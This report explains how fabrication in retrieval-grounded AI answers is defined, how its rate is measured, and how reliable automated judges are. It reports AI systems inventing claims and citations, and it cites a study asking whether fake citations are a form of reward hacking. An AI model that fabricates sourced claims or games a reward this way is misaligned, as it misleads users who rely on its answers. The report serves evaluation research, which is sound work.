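# Fabrication in AI answers based on retrieved sources: how it is defined, how its rate is measured, and how far AI judges can be trusted to detect it

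## What counts as a fabrication when the model has been given sources?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for making a language model answer from documents instead of from memory alone. When a user asks a question, a search component looks through a collection, such as the web, a company's files or a legal database, and returns a few passages. Software places those passages in the model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to rely on them, and the model generates a retrieval-grounded answer. Many products also have the model add citations, which are links or numbered references to the passage behind each statement. Summarising a document that the user supplies is the same task without the search step, and much of the research on fabrication began with summarisation.

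This procedure does not force the answer to match the passages. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a paper on conflicting sources, notes that a generator may ignore, distort or overgeneralise evidence in its prompt. Some vendors have nevertheless advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had advertised in roughly those terms, and found that each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

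Researchers usually use the term "hallucination", but it covers several different things, so this report uses narrower terms. A claim is a statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. A supported claim appears in the given source or follows from it. An unsupported claim is one that the source does not establish, whether or not it is true. A fabrication is an unsupported claim with invented content, presented as if it came from the sources. Some unsupported claims are not fabrications, such as a date the model garbled from the passage or a correct fact it added from its training data.

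Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or label another model's answer. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model answers with human labels, includes one such prompt. It contains the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, and instructs the judge to list every stretch of the answer that conflicts with the passages or has no basis in them. Other checkers are small classifiers trained only for this task. The company Vectara uses one to score models on a public leaderboard, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). "Verifier" here means either kind of checker.

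### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness, also called groundedness, is the degree to which an answer says only what its sources support. Factuality is whether a claim is true, whether or not the sources support it. With a good source, the two standards usually lead to the same verdict, but they differ in two situations.

A claim can be true even though the source does not contain it. Niu and colleagues give the example of a restaurant overview which states that the restaurant takes credit cards, when the data in the prompt do not mention cards. The restaurant may well take them, but the claim is still unsupported.

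In the other case, the source itself is wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this claim would be faithful even though it is false, and one that correctly says water is odourless would be unfaithful.

There is a practical reason to judge an answer only against its sources, even though this can mean marking down a true sentence and passing a false one. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for finding unfaithful claims, gives the example of a user who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The right evidence is the company's current documentation, since plans differ and change, and what the model learned in training may be out of date. If the retrieved documents are the only admissible evidence, an auditor can settle every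 claim by reading them. However, a faithfulness score does not measure the quality of the sources, so someone has to assess that separately.

### Where the definitions come from

Researchers borrowed the word "hallucination" from psychology, according to *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023). *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacks support in the input document. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as supported.

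Maynez and colleagues then divided hallucinations by where the content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. One system, given a BBC article about the London mayoral race, called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, although the article mentioned him only as a rival candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain, as when another system gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name "Nigel".

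Either kind can happen to be true, and Maynez and colleagues called the true cases factual hallucinations. The BBC article never gave the year of the election, but a journalist's summary and one model's summary both correctly gave it as 2016. Annotators found hallucinated content in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, nearly all of it extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues considered additions acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also held that true additions could improve summaries. Few of the models' additions would have met Maynez and colleagues' standard, since over 90% of the best system's hallucinations were wrong. That system dates from 2020, and the proportion could be very different for current models.

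In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined acceptable sentences rather than fabricated ones. Their standard, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), requires the system to supply a source passage P along with its sentence s. The sentence must be interpretable in its context, and an ordinary listener must be willing to affirm "According to P, s".

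Annotators apply this test to what a sentence means in context, which often includes more than it states explicitly. In an exchange about George Harrison's first solo album, the reply "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. If P gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968, the reply passes even though the number 25 appears nowhere in P, because AIS allows arithmetic on the source. Rashkin and colleagues concede that some such cases are hard to judge. For example, a system could add the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and state that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the annotator has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

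Some sentences that would pass under the 2020 definition fail under AIS. A sentence fails if it has no source attached, even if a supporting document exists somewhere, or if it is too ambiguous to interpret. AIS does not measure whether a sentence is true.

RAGTruth brought these ideas to retrieval. Niu and colleagues collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models, covering question answering, news summaries and short overviews of businesses written from structured data. Human annotators marked each hallucinated span and sorted it into one of four types:

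- Evident conflict: the answer plainly contradicts the source. A report that most of the injured travelled to Kathmandu by road becomes a statement that a team airlifted them.
- Subtle conflict: a change of wording alters the meaning. A rule against "disparaging" trademarks becomes a rule against "disqualified" ones.
- Evident baseless information: the answer contains an invented detail. A source reports that a couple divorced in 1968 and that the woman met the surviving members of a band at a premiere in 2006. The answer adds that the couple later reconciled.
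- Subtle baseless information: the answer adds an inference, a nuance or an assumption. A recipe that lists onions becomes a recipe that lists cooked onions.

Evident baseless information is the type closest to fabrication as defined above. RAGTruth adds a separate grade for subtle cases to the older schemes, which treat a slight change in meaning and an invented event as the same kind of failure.

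RAGTruth counts information that isn't in the sources as a hallucination even if it is true, because models often get detailed facts wrong and RAG applications usually tell the model to avoid unsourced facts. Annotators also tagged the spans that may be true, so that users of the data can apply a looser rule. These make up 1,928 of the 14,289 spans marked as hallucinations, or 13.5%. For question answering, the published counts add up to 846 of 2,927 spans, or about 29%.

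Under another RAGTruth rule, annotators mark a hallucination when an answer treats an empty field in the structured data as a "no", for example by stating that a business has no outdoor seating when that entry is blank. This rule accounts for 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's business overviews, so accepting a blank entry as a fair basis for "no" would cut that model's count by more than half.

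All these shares also depend on what the annotators noticed. Yu and colleagues report that re-annotating 408 RAGTruth responses raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865.

FaithBench, a set of news and encyclopaedia-style passages with summaries by ten models, includes a label for disputed cases. Bao and colleagues label suspect text as Unwanted, Benign or Questionable. Unwanted text is a clear hallucination that a reader would not welcome. It is intrinsic if the passage contradicts the claim, and extrinsic if the claim is neither supported, nor inferable, nor factual. Benign text is also a clear hallucination, but readers find it acceptable because world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it. Text is Questionable when the verdict may depend on who is judging. A summary with no suspect text is labelled Consistent.

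The two middle labels, Questionable and Benign, reflect real disagreement among annotators. Most of the annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, yet their agreement when working independently was sometimes no better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.748 after discussion for the Consistent and Unwanted labels, but only 0.58 once Questionable became a separate category. Evaluators who use the data must choose how to treat the middle labels, and their choice changes the ranking of models. If only Unwanted counts as hallucination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49% of summaries and ranked fourth of ten. If Questionable and Benign count too, its rate rises to 84% and it falls to joint seventh. Both percentages are far above what ordinary documents would give, because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors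 disagreed. Tamber and colleagues avoid this choice by leaving out Benign and Questionable summaries when they test verifiers.

The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have shifted. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination only had to misrepresent the document. The article did not contradict the claim that Khan was a former mayor, but it gave no basis for it. In the 2023 paper on domain-specific summarisation and in FaithBench, "intrinsic" means that the source contradicts the claim. The meaning of "extrinsic" has changed more. A correct "2016" is extrinsic under the 2020 definition but would be Benign in FaithBench. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that separates hallucination from factuality, defines "extrinsic" relative to the model's training data instead of the document in the prompt. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026)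 adopts the newer vocabulary and classifies all the hallucinations in RAGTruth as "intrinsic", including the baseless additions that Maynez and colleagues would have called extrinsic.

Two papers can therefore both report an "extrinsic hallucination rate" but measure different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) sensibly proposes that every evaluation state which reference "world" it uses (a document, a knowledge base, or something else) and what it does when references conflict.

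### Citations that fail, and inventions without citations

People who complain that a system "makes up sources" may have any of three failures in mind, and each needs a different check.

The cited source may not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney over a brief containing case citations that ChatGPT had fabricated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a test for web links. A link is non-resolving if it returns an error or fails to connect. If the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, holds a copy from any date, the link is stale, meaning the page once existed and has since disappeared. If the archive holds no copy, Rao and colleagues call the link hallucinated. The test can mislabel a real page's link as hallucinated, because the archive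 has never visited some real pages. It also cannot detect invented bibliographic details or quotations that do not appear on the cited page, which Rao and colleagues name as related failures.

A citation may link to a real page on the right topic that doesn't support the claim. A link checker can't detect this error, so a person or an automated verifier has to compare the claim with the page. A different retrieved passage may support the claim, in which case the answer is faithful to its sources as a whole but the citation is still wrong.

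Finally, the answer may contain an invented claim with no citation. Any check that starts from the citations will miss it. A judge that reads the whole answer against all the retrieved passages can catch it, and under AIS the sentence fails because the system has supplied no source.

### Confident errors, hedges and abstention

A hedge is wording that expresses doubt, such as "may" or "the passages suggest". Abstention is declining to answer, or stating that the sources do not contain the answer. In their question-answering prompt, Niu and colleagues instruct the model to abstain by replying "Unable to answer based on given passages" if the information is missing. A confident error is a wrong or unsupported claim stated without a hedge, when the model could have hedged or abstained.

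None of the four label schemes records how confidently an answer states a claim. RAGTruth gives an invented side effect the same type whether the answer states it flatly or introduces it with "possibly", so a count of hallucinated spans cannot show how many were confident errors. A verifier can also lose hedges earlier, when it splits an answer into separate claims. If it drops "may", the judge will assess a stronger claim than the answer made. Yu and colleagues instruct their system to keep such qualifiers, along with negations, quantities and dates.

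An evaluation also needs to identify refusals, or a model that refuses everything will look perfectly faithful. Vectara's leaderboard treats responses of five words or fewer as refusals. This rough rule would miss the seven-word refusal in the RAGTruth prompt.

### An invented example

The passage and answer below are invented for illustration. The passage describes a small clinical trial:

> The trial enrolled 40 adults with chronic migraine at a single clinic. Twenty took the drug for 12 weeks and 20 took a placebo. Twelve patients in the drug group and eight in the placebo group reported fewer headaches.

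A user asks what the trial found, and the model's answer contains six claims. The table applies the published RAGTruth and FaithBench definitions to each claim.

| Claim in the answer | Relation to the passage | RAGTruth | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The trial enrolled 40 adults. | Supported | Not marked | Consistent |
| 2. Treatment lasted six months. | Contradicted | Evident conflict | Unwanted (intrinsic) |
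| 3. Three patients left early because of nausea. | Invented | Evident baseless information | Unwanted (extrinsic) |
| 4. Migraine is more common in women than in men. | True, but absent | Evident baseless information, tagged as possibly true | Benign |
| 5. On the drug, 60% of patients reported fewer headaches. | Derived by arithmetic (12 of 20) | Not marked | Consistent |
| 6. The drug may also help people with milder migraine. | Hedged, with no basis in the passage | Subtle baseless information | Questionable |

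The schemes agree on the first three claims but disagree on claim 4. RAGTruth counts it as a hallucination and lets users of the data decide whether to accept it. FaithBench also counts it as a hallucination, but one that readers may welcome. AIS has no such middle category. The claim fails because a listener could not affirm the statement "according to the passage, migraine is more common in women."

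Claim 5 should pass under every definition, although the wording leaves some room for argument. RAGTruth's judge prompt exempts whatever a reader can infer from the passages, but its description of subtle baseless information includes "inferred details". FaithBench's Benign label covers content supported by logical reasoning, and a strict annotator could give the percentage that label.

Claim 6 is the hardest to classify. The passage contains nothing about milder migraine, so a strict reader will count the claim as a fabrication even with its hedge. A more lenient reader will reply that "may" makes it a very weak claim. Without the hedge, it would be a confident error of the same kind as claim 3.

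RAGTruth therefore marks four of the six claims, while FaithBench gives two, three or four, depending on whether the evaluator counts the Questionable and Benign labels. Many studies lose this difference by reducing each answer to a single yes or no. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, uses RAGTruth's labels but treats any answer with at least one marked span as hallucinated. By that rule, claims 2 and 3 are enough to make the invented answer count as hallucinated under both schemes. Without those two claims, RAGTruth would still mark the answer as hallucinated, but the worst label it could receive from FaithBench would be Questionable.

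## How is a fabrication rate calculated?

Most published rates start from a simple fraction. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a paper that presents a toolkit for scoring RAG systems, define the faithfulness F of an answer as:

F = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims in the answer

The share of unsupported claims is 1 − F. Two of the six claims in the invented answer about the migraine trial pass under RAGTruth's rules, so F is 2/6, or 33%. If only FaithBench's Unwanted label counts as a failure, four claims pass and F is 67%. In both cases, 1 − F is an upper limit on the fabrication rate because it also includes garbled dates and true additions.

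To calculate a fabrication rate, an evaluator chooses questions and sources, generates answers, splits them into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, finds the relevant evidence, decides whether it supports the claim, and adds up the verdicts. Each step can change the result.

### Questions and prompts

The same model can have very different fabrication rates depending on which questions it is asked. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found a 37-fold difference in hallucination rates between question domains, although it tested very small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) and larger ones may vary less. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested three systems on short biographies and scored each by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT, which answered without searching the web, scored 80% on well-known people and 16% on obscure ones. PerplexityAI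 searched the web before answering, but its score still fell by about half for the most obscure people.

The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open-weight models, which answered from memory. Nine of them had gone through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. An estimated 34% of these nine models' answers contained a fabricated citation under a neutral prompt, compared with 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, the share was about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise.

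### Splitting answers into claims

A language model usually splits the answer into claims, and it can change their meaning in the process. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of an answer with a false claim about a man named Lanny Flaherty. If the model rewrites the claim as the true statement that he was born on December 18, 1949, the verifier will pass it and the error won't be counted. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by copying claims word for word.

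Such rewriting errors may be rare with a good splitter. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original answer. Another 13 (3.2%) were accurate, but a reader could not understand them without the surrounding text.

A harder problem is that nobody has defined where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It divides naturally into two claims, one per state, but one could also extract "at least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists". Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, cite earlier work in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography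 and another produced 32.9. If each biography contains one unsupported claim, and the finer method only divides the supported text further, the unsupported rate is 5.0% by the coarser method and 3.0% by the finer one for the same biographies.

Splitters also leave out some sentences. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's tool, skips sentences with nothing to verify, such as opinions. It also skips any sentence that remains ambiguous in context, even if part of it is clear. One of their examples is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Skipping such sentences avoids guesswork, but it removes them from both the numerator and the denominator. If ambiguous sentences are unsupported more often than clear ones, the measured rate will be too low.

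### Adding context and finding evidence

A verifier given only the sentence "She won a medal in 1986" can't check it, because the sentence doesn't identify "she". Decontextualization addresses this problem by rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning when it stands alone. Replacing "she" with a name may not be enough. In Gunjal and Durrett's example, the name Ann Jansson could match evidence about the wrong person unless the claim specifies the Swedish footballer.

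Too much context causes the opposite error. If the rewritten claim also includes Jansson's date of birth and her club, a document that confirms the medal but omits the birthday no longer supports the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett tested this by rewriting claims from long ChatGPT answers with two prompts, then generating artificial evidence that supported the central fact but left out one of the added details. The verdict flipped from supported to unsupported for 3.9% of all claims with the stricter prompt and 13.4% with the looser one. They read the flipped claims and judged that 43.8% and 72.5% of them, respectively, contained excess information, or about 1.7% and 9.7% of all claims. They generated the evidence to expose this problem, so ordinary documents might cause fewer flips.

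Metropolitansky and Larson suggest testing whether a claim has enough context by adding as much context as possible, checking both versions, and seeing whether the verdict changes. For example, if John Smith was speaking about electric vehicles on a podcast, a fact-checker given only the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and wrongly reject the claim.

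In a RAG evaluation, the evidence is already in the prompt, but the evaluator still has to decide which parts of it to check each claim against. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) compares two conventions. Ragas checks each claim against everything the system retrieved, while the CiteF1 metric checks it only against the sources cited for it. A supported claim with the wrong citation therefore passes under Ragas but fails under CiteF1.

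When the evidence is a large collection such as Wikipedia, the checker has to search it again, and a true claim looks unsupported if the checker misses the page that confirms it. Human annotators also miss pages. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and found three of the labels wrong. In one case, the annotator had read the page about Zamfir Arbore but not the page that confirmed the claim, which was about the newspaper where he worked.

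Leaving out the evidence altogether is much worse. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims written by an older model, InstructGPT. With no evidence in the prompt, ChatGPT rated 82% of the claims as supported, while human annotators rated 42.5% as supported. When the prompt included retrieved Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's figure fell to 47.6%.

### The main types of verifier

Entailment classifiers are small models trained to decide whether one text follows from another. They score a claim against a source, and the evaluator sets the cut-off above which the claim counts as supported. Vectara's leaderboard uses one called HHEM, whose open version has only 110 million parameters. Tamber and colleagues describe two others, AlignScore and MiniCheck. AlignScore was trained on several tasks that involve comparing the meaning of texts, and it compares a claim with the source one chunk at a time.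 MiniCheck's developers had too few human-labelled errors to train on, so they had GPT-4 write artificial ones. These classifiers need little computing power, which makes them practical for a leaderboard that covers more than 130 models.

Other evaluators have a general-purpose language model judge the claims one by one. Ragas first prompts the model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. In a second prompt, it gives the model the retrieved passages and the statements, and requests a short explanation and a yes or no for each statement. The automated version of FActScore retrieves passages for each claim separately, then asks the model whether the claim is true or false.

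Evaluators can also give the judge the whole answer at once, as in the RAGTruth prompt, or ask it for a single score. This avoids the problems of splitting and rewriting, but according to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, one invented detail can get lost among correct sentences.

The evidence on whether splitting answers into claims helps is mixed. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, once with the page's introduction and once without it. Human annotators chose the more faithful answer in each pair. Claim-by-claim scoring agreed with the annotators 95% of the time, compared with 72% when the judge gave each whole answer a score from 0 to 10, and 54% when it picked the better answer. The test was easy, though, because one answer in each pair came from memory and the two probably differed a lot. Random tie-breaking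 may also have lowered the 72% figure.

Tamber and colleagues set the harder task of deciding whether individual summaries from four datasets contained a hallucination. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o averaged 73% when it judged claims and about 77% when it judged whole summaries, but the prompts also differed, so splitting the summaries into claims may not have caused the gap. The smaller of two MiniCheck models did better on claims (69%) than on whole summaries (63%).

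A verifier can also produce an accurate total from inaccurate verdicts. In Min and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a method built on a smaller LLaMA model. However, most of ChatGPT's errors were unsupported claims that it passed, so its overall scores tended to be too high. The LLaMA method wrongly passed some claims and wrongly rejected others, and these errors largely cancelled out. Its scores were closer to the human ones for two of the three systems, but ChatGPT would have been better for identifying which sentences to distrust.

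### Counting claims, answers or citations

Suppose a system writes 100 answers with ten claims each, and 40 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. The rate by claim is 4%. The rate by answer, meaning the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, depends on how the unsupported claims are distributed. It is 10% if ten answers contain four each, and 40% if 40 answers contain one each. If each claim independently has a 4% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all ten claims in an answer are supported is 0.96^10, so the expected rate by answer is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%.

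The same formula shows what happens as answers get longer:

| Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 18% |
| 10 | 4% | 34% |
| 20 | 4% | 56% |
| 40 | 4% | 80% |

In Min and colleagues' study, PerplexityAI's biographies contained 40.8 claims on average, and GPT-4's contained 60.8. If errors are independent, a system that writes 40-claim answers would need an error rate of about 0.26% per claim to keep the share of answers with an error at 10%. Comparing models by that share therefore penalises those that write longer answers, even if their individual claims are just as reliable. If the rate is calculated per claim instead, a model can lower it by padding its answers with safe statements copied from the source.

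Real errors also depend on where a claim appears. Min and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards the end of a biography in all three systems. They suggest that models have learned the facts that usually come first, such as nationality and profession, better than later details, and that early mistakes lead to further ones.

Even two rates by claim may not be comparable, because an evaluator can either pool all the claims or, as FActScore does, calculate F for each answer and average the results. If one answer has two claims and another has 38, and each has one unsupported claim, pooling gives 2 out of 40, or 5%. Averaging 50% and 2.6% gives 26%, because the short answer counts as much as the long one.

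A fabrication rate can also be calculated per citation. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models to write short academic paragraphs with reference lists, without access to outside sources. Under the basic prompt, which requested five references, their software could confirm that 38% of Claude Sonnet's citations existed. Very few of the answers had every citation confirmed. If citations were independent, the expected share would be 0.38^5, or less than 1%. Counting by citation also misses invented claims that have no citation.

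Naboulsi calculates the rate per answer, counting an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations is fabricated. Asking for citations raised the number of citations per answer, which gave each answer more chances to be counted as fabricated. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect of asking for them on the fabrication rate shrank substantially but did not disappear.

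### Refusals and irrelevant claims

If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and fabricates something in 10 of its 80 answers, its fabrication rate is 10% of questions or 12.5% of answers. Both rates are valid, since the first is the risk in asking a question and the second is the risk in relying on an answer. The choice between them can reverse a ranking. A second model that answers all 100 questions and fabricates something in 11 answers has a rate of 11% either way, which is worse than the first model's rate per question but better than its rate per answer.

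A rate calculated by claim is undefined for a refusal, because a refusal contains no claims about the subject and F becomes 0 ÷ 0. FActScore leaves refusals out, and Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, compared with 0.5% for InstructGPT. If ChatGPT declined the harder names, leaving them out probably improved its score.

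Naboulsi includes refusals in the total and counts any answer without citations as free of fabrication. By this measure, 33.6% of answers contained a fabricated citation, while 41.2% cited nothing. Excluding the answers without citations would raise the rate to about 57%. Many of those answers were not deliberate refusals, because the raw models in the study often ignored requests for citations. One of these models included a citation in only 5.3% of its answers.

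Partial refusals also complicate the calculation, because a system can lose marks for admitting that it found little. In one case, annotators marked PerplexityAI's statement that Zamfir Arbore's life "is not well-documented" as unsupported.

Irrelevant claims can also inflate a fabrication rate. Min and colleagues' annotators labelled claims as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and FActScore keeps the irrelevant ones in the denominator. From the published label counts, about 12% of PerplexityAI's claims were unsupported and about 16% were irrelevant, often because the system had copied search results that had little to do with the person. Subtracting its score of 71.5% from 100% would count both groups as fabricated. With irrelevant claims removed, its score would be 85%, and ChatGPT's would rise from 58% to 65%. These 2023 scores are out of date, but the same error is still possible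 with any faithfulness score that counts irrelevant claims this way.

### Items that cannot be checked

Some claims and citations cannot be verified because a page has disappeared, a database is incomplete or the wording is too vague. Zhao and colleagues' study shows that these cases can greatly affect the fabrication rate. The study concerns citations from memory, but the rate is calculated the same way for retrieved sources.

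Their software looked up each of 17,443 citations in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match from 0 to 1. The title made up 60% of the score, and the authors, year and venue made up the rest. The software classed a citation as existing if it scored 0.85 or more, and as fabricated if it scored below 0.60 or had no match. It left the rest unresolved, which was 36–61% of citations, depending on the model and prompt.

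Zhao and colleagues then checked a sample of 100 citations by hand. Of the 35 unresolved citations in the sample, 16 turned out to be fabricated and four were real, while 15 remained unresolved. So the unresolved group was neither mostly harmless nor entirely fake. GPT-4o's results under the basic prompt were 23.5% existing, 28.1% fabricated and 48.4% unresolved, and those figures allow four different fabrication rates:

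| Treatment of unresolved citations | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Count none as fabricated | 28.1% |
| Count 16 in 35 as fabricated, as in the hand check | 50.2% |
| Leave them all out | 54.5% |
| Count all as fabricated | 76.5% |

The second row is the most informative, but it is based on 35 citations. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 35 is roughly 30% to 62%, so GPT-4o's rate would be between 43% and 58%. The estimate also assumes that unresolved citations from GPT-4o are fabricated as often as those from the other three models. Zhao and colleagues made the same adjustment for every model and prompt, and the fabrication rates rose to between 33% and 75%. The differences between models and prompts stayed in the same direction, so those findings are more reliable than any single rate.

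Further checking can reduce the number of unverifiable citations. In Naboulsi's study, database searches left 35.4% of citations unverifiable. A language model with web access then rechecked these and the citations that the databases had marked as fabricated. The main analysis excluded the 355 of 43,200 answers whose citations were all still unverifiable. When Naboulsi instead counted every remaining unverifiable citation as fabricated, the fully trained models' estimated fabrication rate on questions about real but little-cited work rose only from 56.7% to 59.4%, presumably because few citations were still unverifiable after the second check.

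### Sampling error

A fabrication rate is measured on a limited set of questions, so another set would have given a somewhat different rate. For n independent answers with a measured rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval is about p ± two standard errors. If 10 of 100 answers contain a fabrication, the interval is roughly 4% to 16%. If 100 of 1,000 do, it is about 8% to 12%. Two models that score 10% and 13% on a test of 100 questions could easily rank in the opposite order on another 100.

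Counting claims does not fully solve this, even though 100 answers can yield 1,000 claims. The formula requires independent observations, and claims from one answer share a question, a set of passages and often a mistake. If a model confuses two people with the same name in its first sentence, most of what follows will be wrong for the same reason. For 40 unsupported claims in 1,000, the formula gives an interval of 2.8% to 5.2%, which is therefore too narrow.

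If the 40 unsupported claims are in ten answers, four in each, uncertainty should be measured by answer rather than by claim, which widens the interval to about 1.6% to 6.4%. In effect, the 1,000 claims provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. Longer answers to the same questions would add claims but might add little information.

The cluster bootstrap is a common way to account for citations from the same prompt not being independent. Zhao and colleagues drew 144 prompts at random with replacement from their original 144, kept all the citations that belonged to each, recalculated the fabrication rate, and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. For GPT-4o's fabrication rate of 28.1%, the interval was 23.9% to 32.7%. Treating the roughly 716 citations as independent would have given 24.8% to 31.4%, which is too narrow. Naboulsi handles the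 same problem by counting answers instead of citations and, because all twelve AI models answered the same questions, by using a statistical model that gives each question its own baseline difficulty.

Two rates are best compared using the interval around the difference between them. Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed citations was 38.1% (interval 33.5–42.6%) under the basic prompt and 47.5% (42.5–52.3%) when the prompt asked for a survey of related work. Zhao and colleagues' interval for the difference runs from 2.8 to 16.2 percentage points. Because it excludes zero, it is evidence that the change was not due to chance, even though the two separate intervals overlap slightly.

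These intervals cover only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the questions. Zhao and colleagues used one template for each type of prompt and one phrasing for each question, so they could not measure how much the rates would change with different wording. If the verifier is biased and passes a fifth of all unsupported claims, a larger sample will not correct the error and will only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

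## How often do models add unsupported claims to documents they are given?

Models add unsupported claims even when summarising a supplied document. This is one of the simplest settings in which to measure faithfulness, because the model doesn't have to search, the document contains everything it needs, and the evaluator knows which text to check the summary against. On Vectara's public leaderboard in late 2025, the verifier flagged about 3% of summaries from the best-scoring model and more than 10% from several of the most capable models.

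### Vectara's summarisation test

Vectara tests a model by having it summarize a set of articles, one at a time. It tells the model to be concise and factual, to write no more than 20% of the article's length, and not to use inference or outside knowledge. HHEM, Vectara's entailment classifier, then compares each summary with its article and scores it from 0 to 1. Vectara counts summaries that score below 0.5 as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is their share of all the summaries.

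This is a rate by answer. It counts the summaries that HHEM flags, and a careful reader may flag different ones. The leaderboard measures faithfulness, although Vectara describes it as a measure of "factuality".

The prompt includes a fixed sentence for the model to use if it can't summarise the text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes an answer rate, the share of articles that the model did summarise. Its chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, but even a few refusals can noticeably lower the hallucination rate. For example, a model that refuses 5% of the articles and hallucinates in 3.3% of its summaries of the rest would have a published rate of 3.3%. If it had summarised the refused articles too and hallucinated in every one, its rate would be 8.1%.

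Vectara has a commercial interest in the results, since high rates make its products look more necessary. It sells retrieval products, including access to HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. That is not evidence that Vectara skewed the test, but outsiders can't repeat it because the articles are private. Keeping them private also prevents developers from training their models on the test.

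### Why the rates rose in late 2025

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 short articles, and the best models had hallucination rates of around 1%. Many models had similar scores by 2025, so the test no longer separated them well. A measured rate of 1% on 1,000 articles has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%, which is too wide to reliably rank a model at 0.8% above one at 1.4%.

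In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with 7,731 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words. They cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance. Vectara rates about half of them as low in complexity, such as a news feature about panic attacks, and the rest as high, such as a technical manual's description of how a chip's pin settings determine its startup.

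The rates on the new test were much higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate in Vectara's chart, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. With this many articles, the sampling error is only about 0.4 percentage points either way for Flash-Lite and 0.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, so chance cannot explain the gap between them.

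Rates rose from around 1% to these figures because the test changed, not because models became less faithful. Vectara ran many of the same models on both tests. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally rose with article length.

The prompt limits each summary to a share of the article's length, so longer articles can have longer summaries. A longer summary is more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim, even if the error rate per claim stays the same. If one claim in 1,000 is unsupported and errors are independent, about 1% of 10-claim summaries contain an unsupported claim, compared with 9.5% of 100-claim summaries. Vectara's breakdown by article length therefore can't separate the part of the rise due to longer summaries from the part due to a higher error rate per claim.

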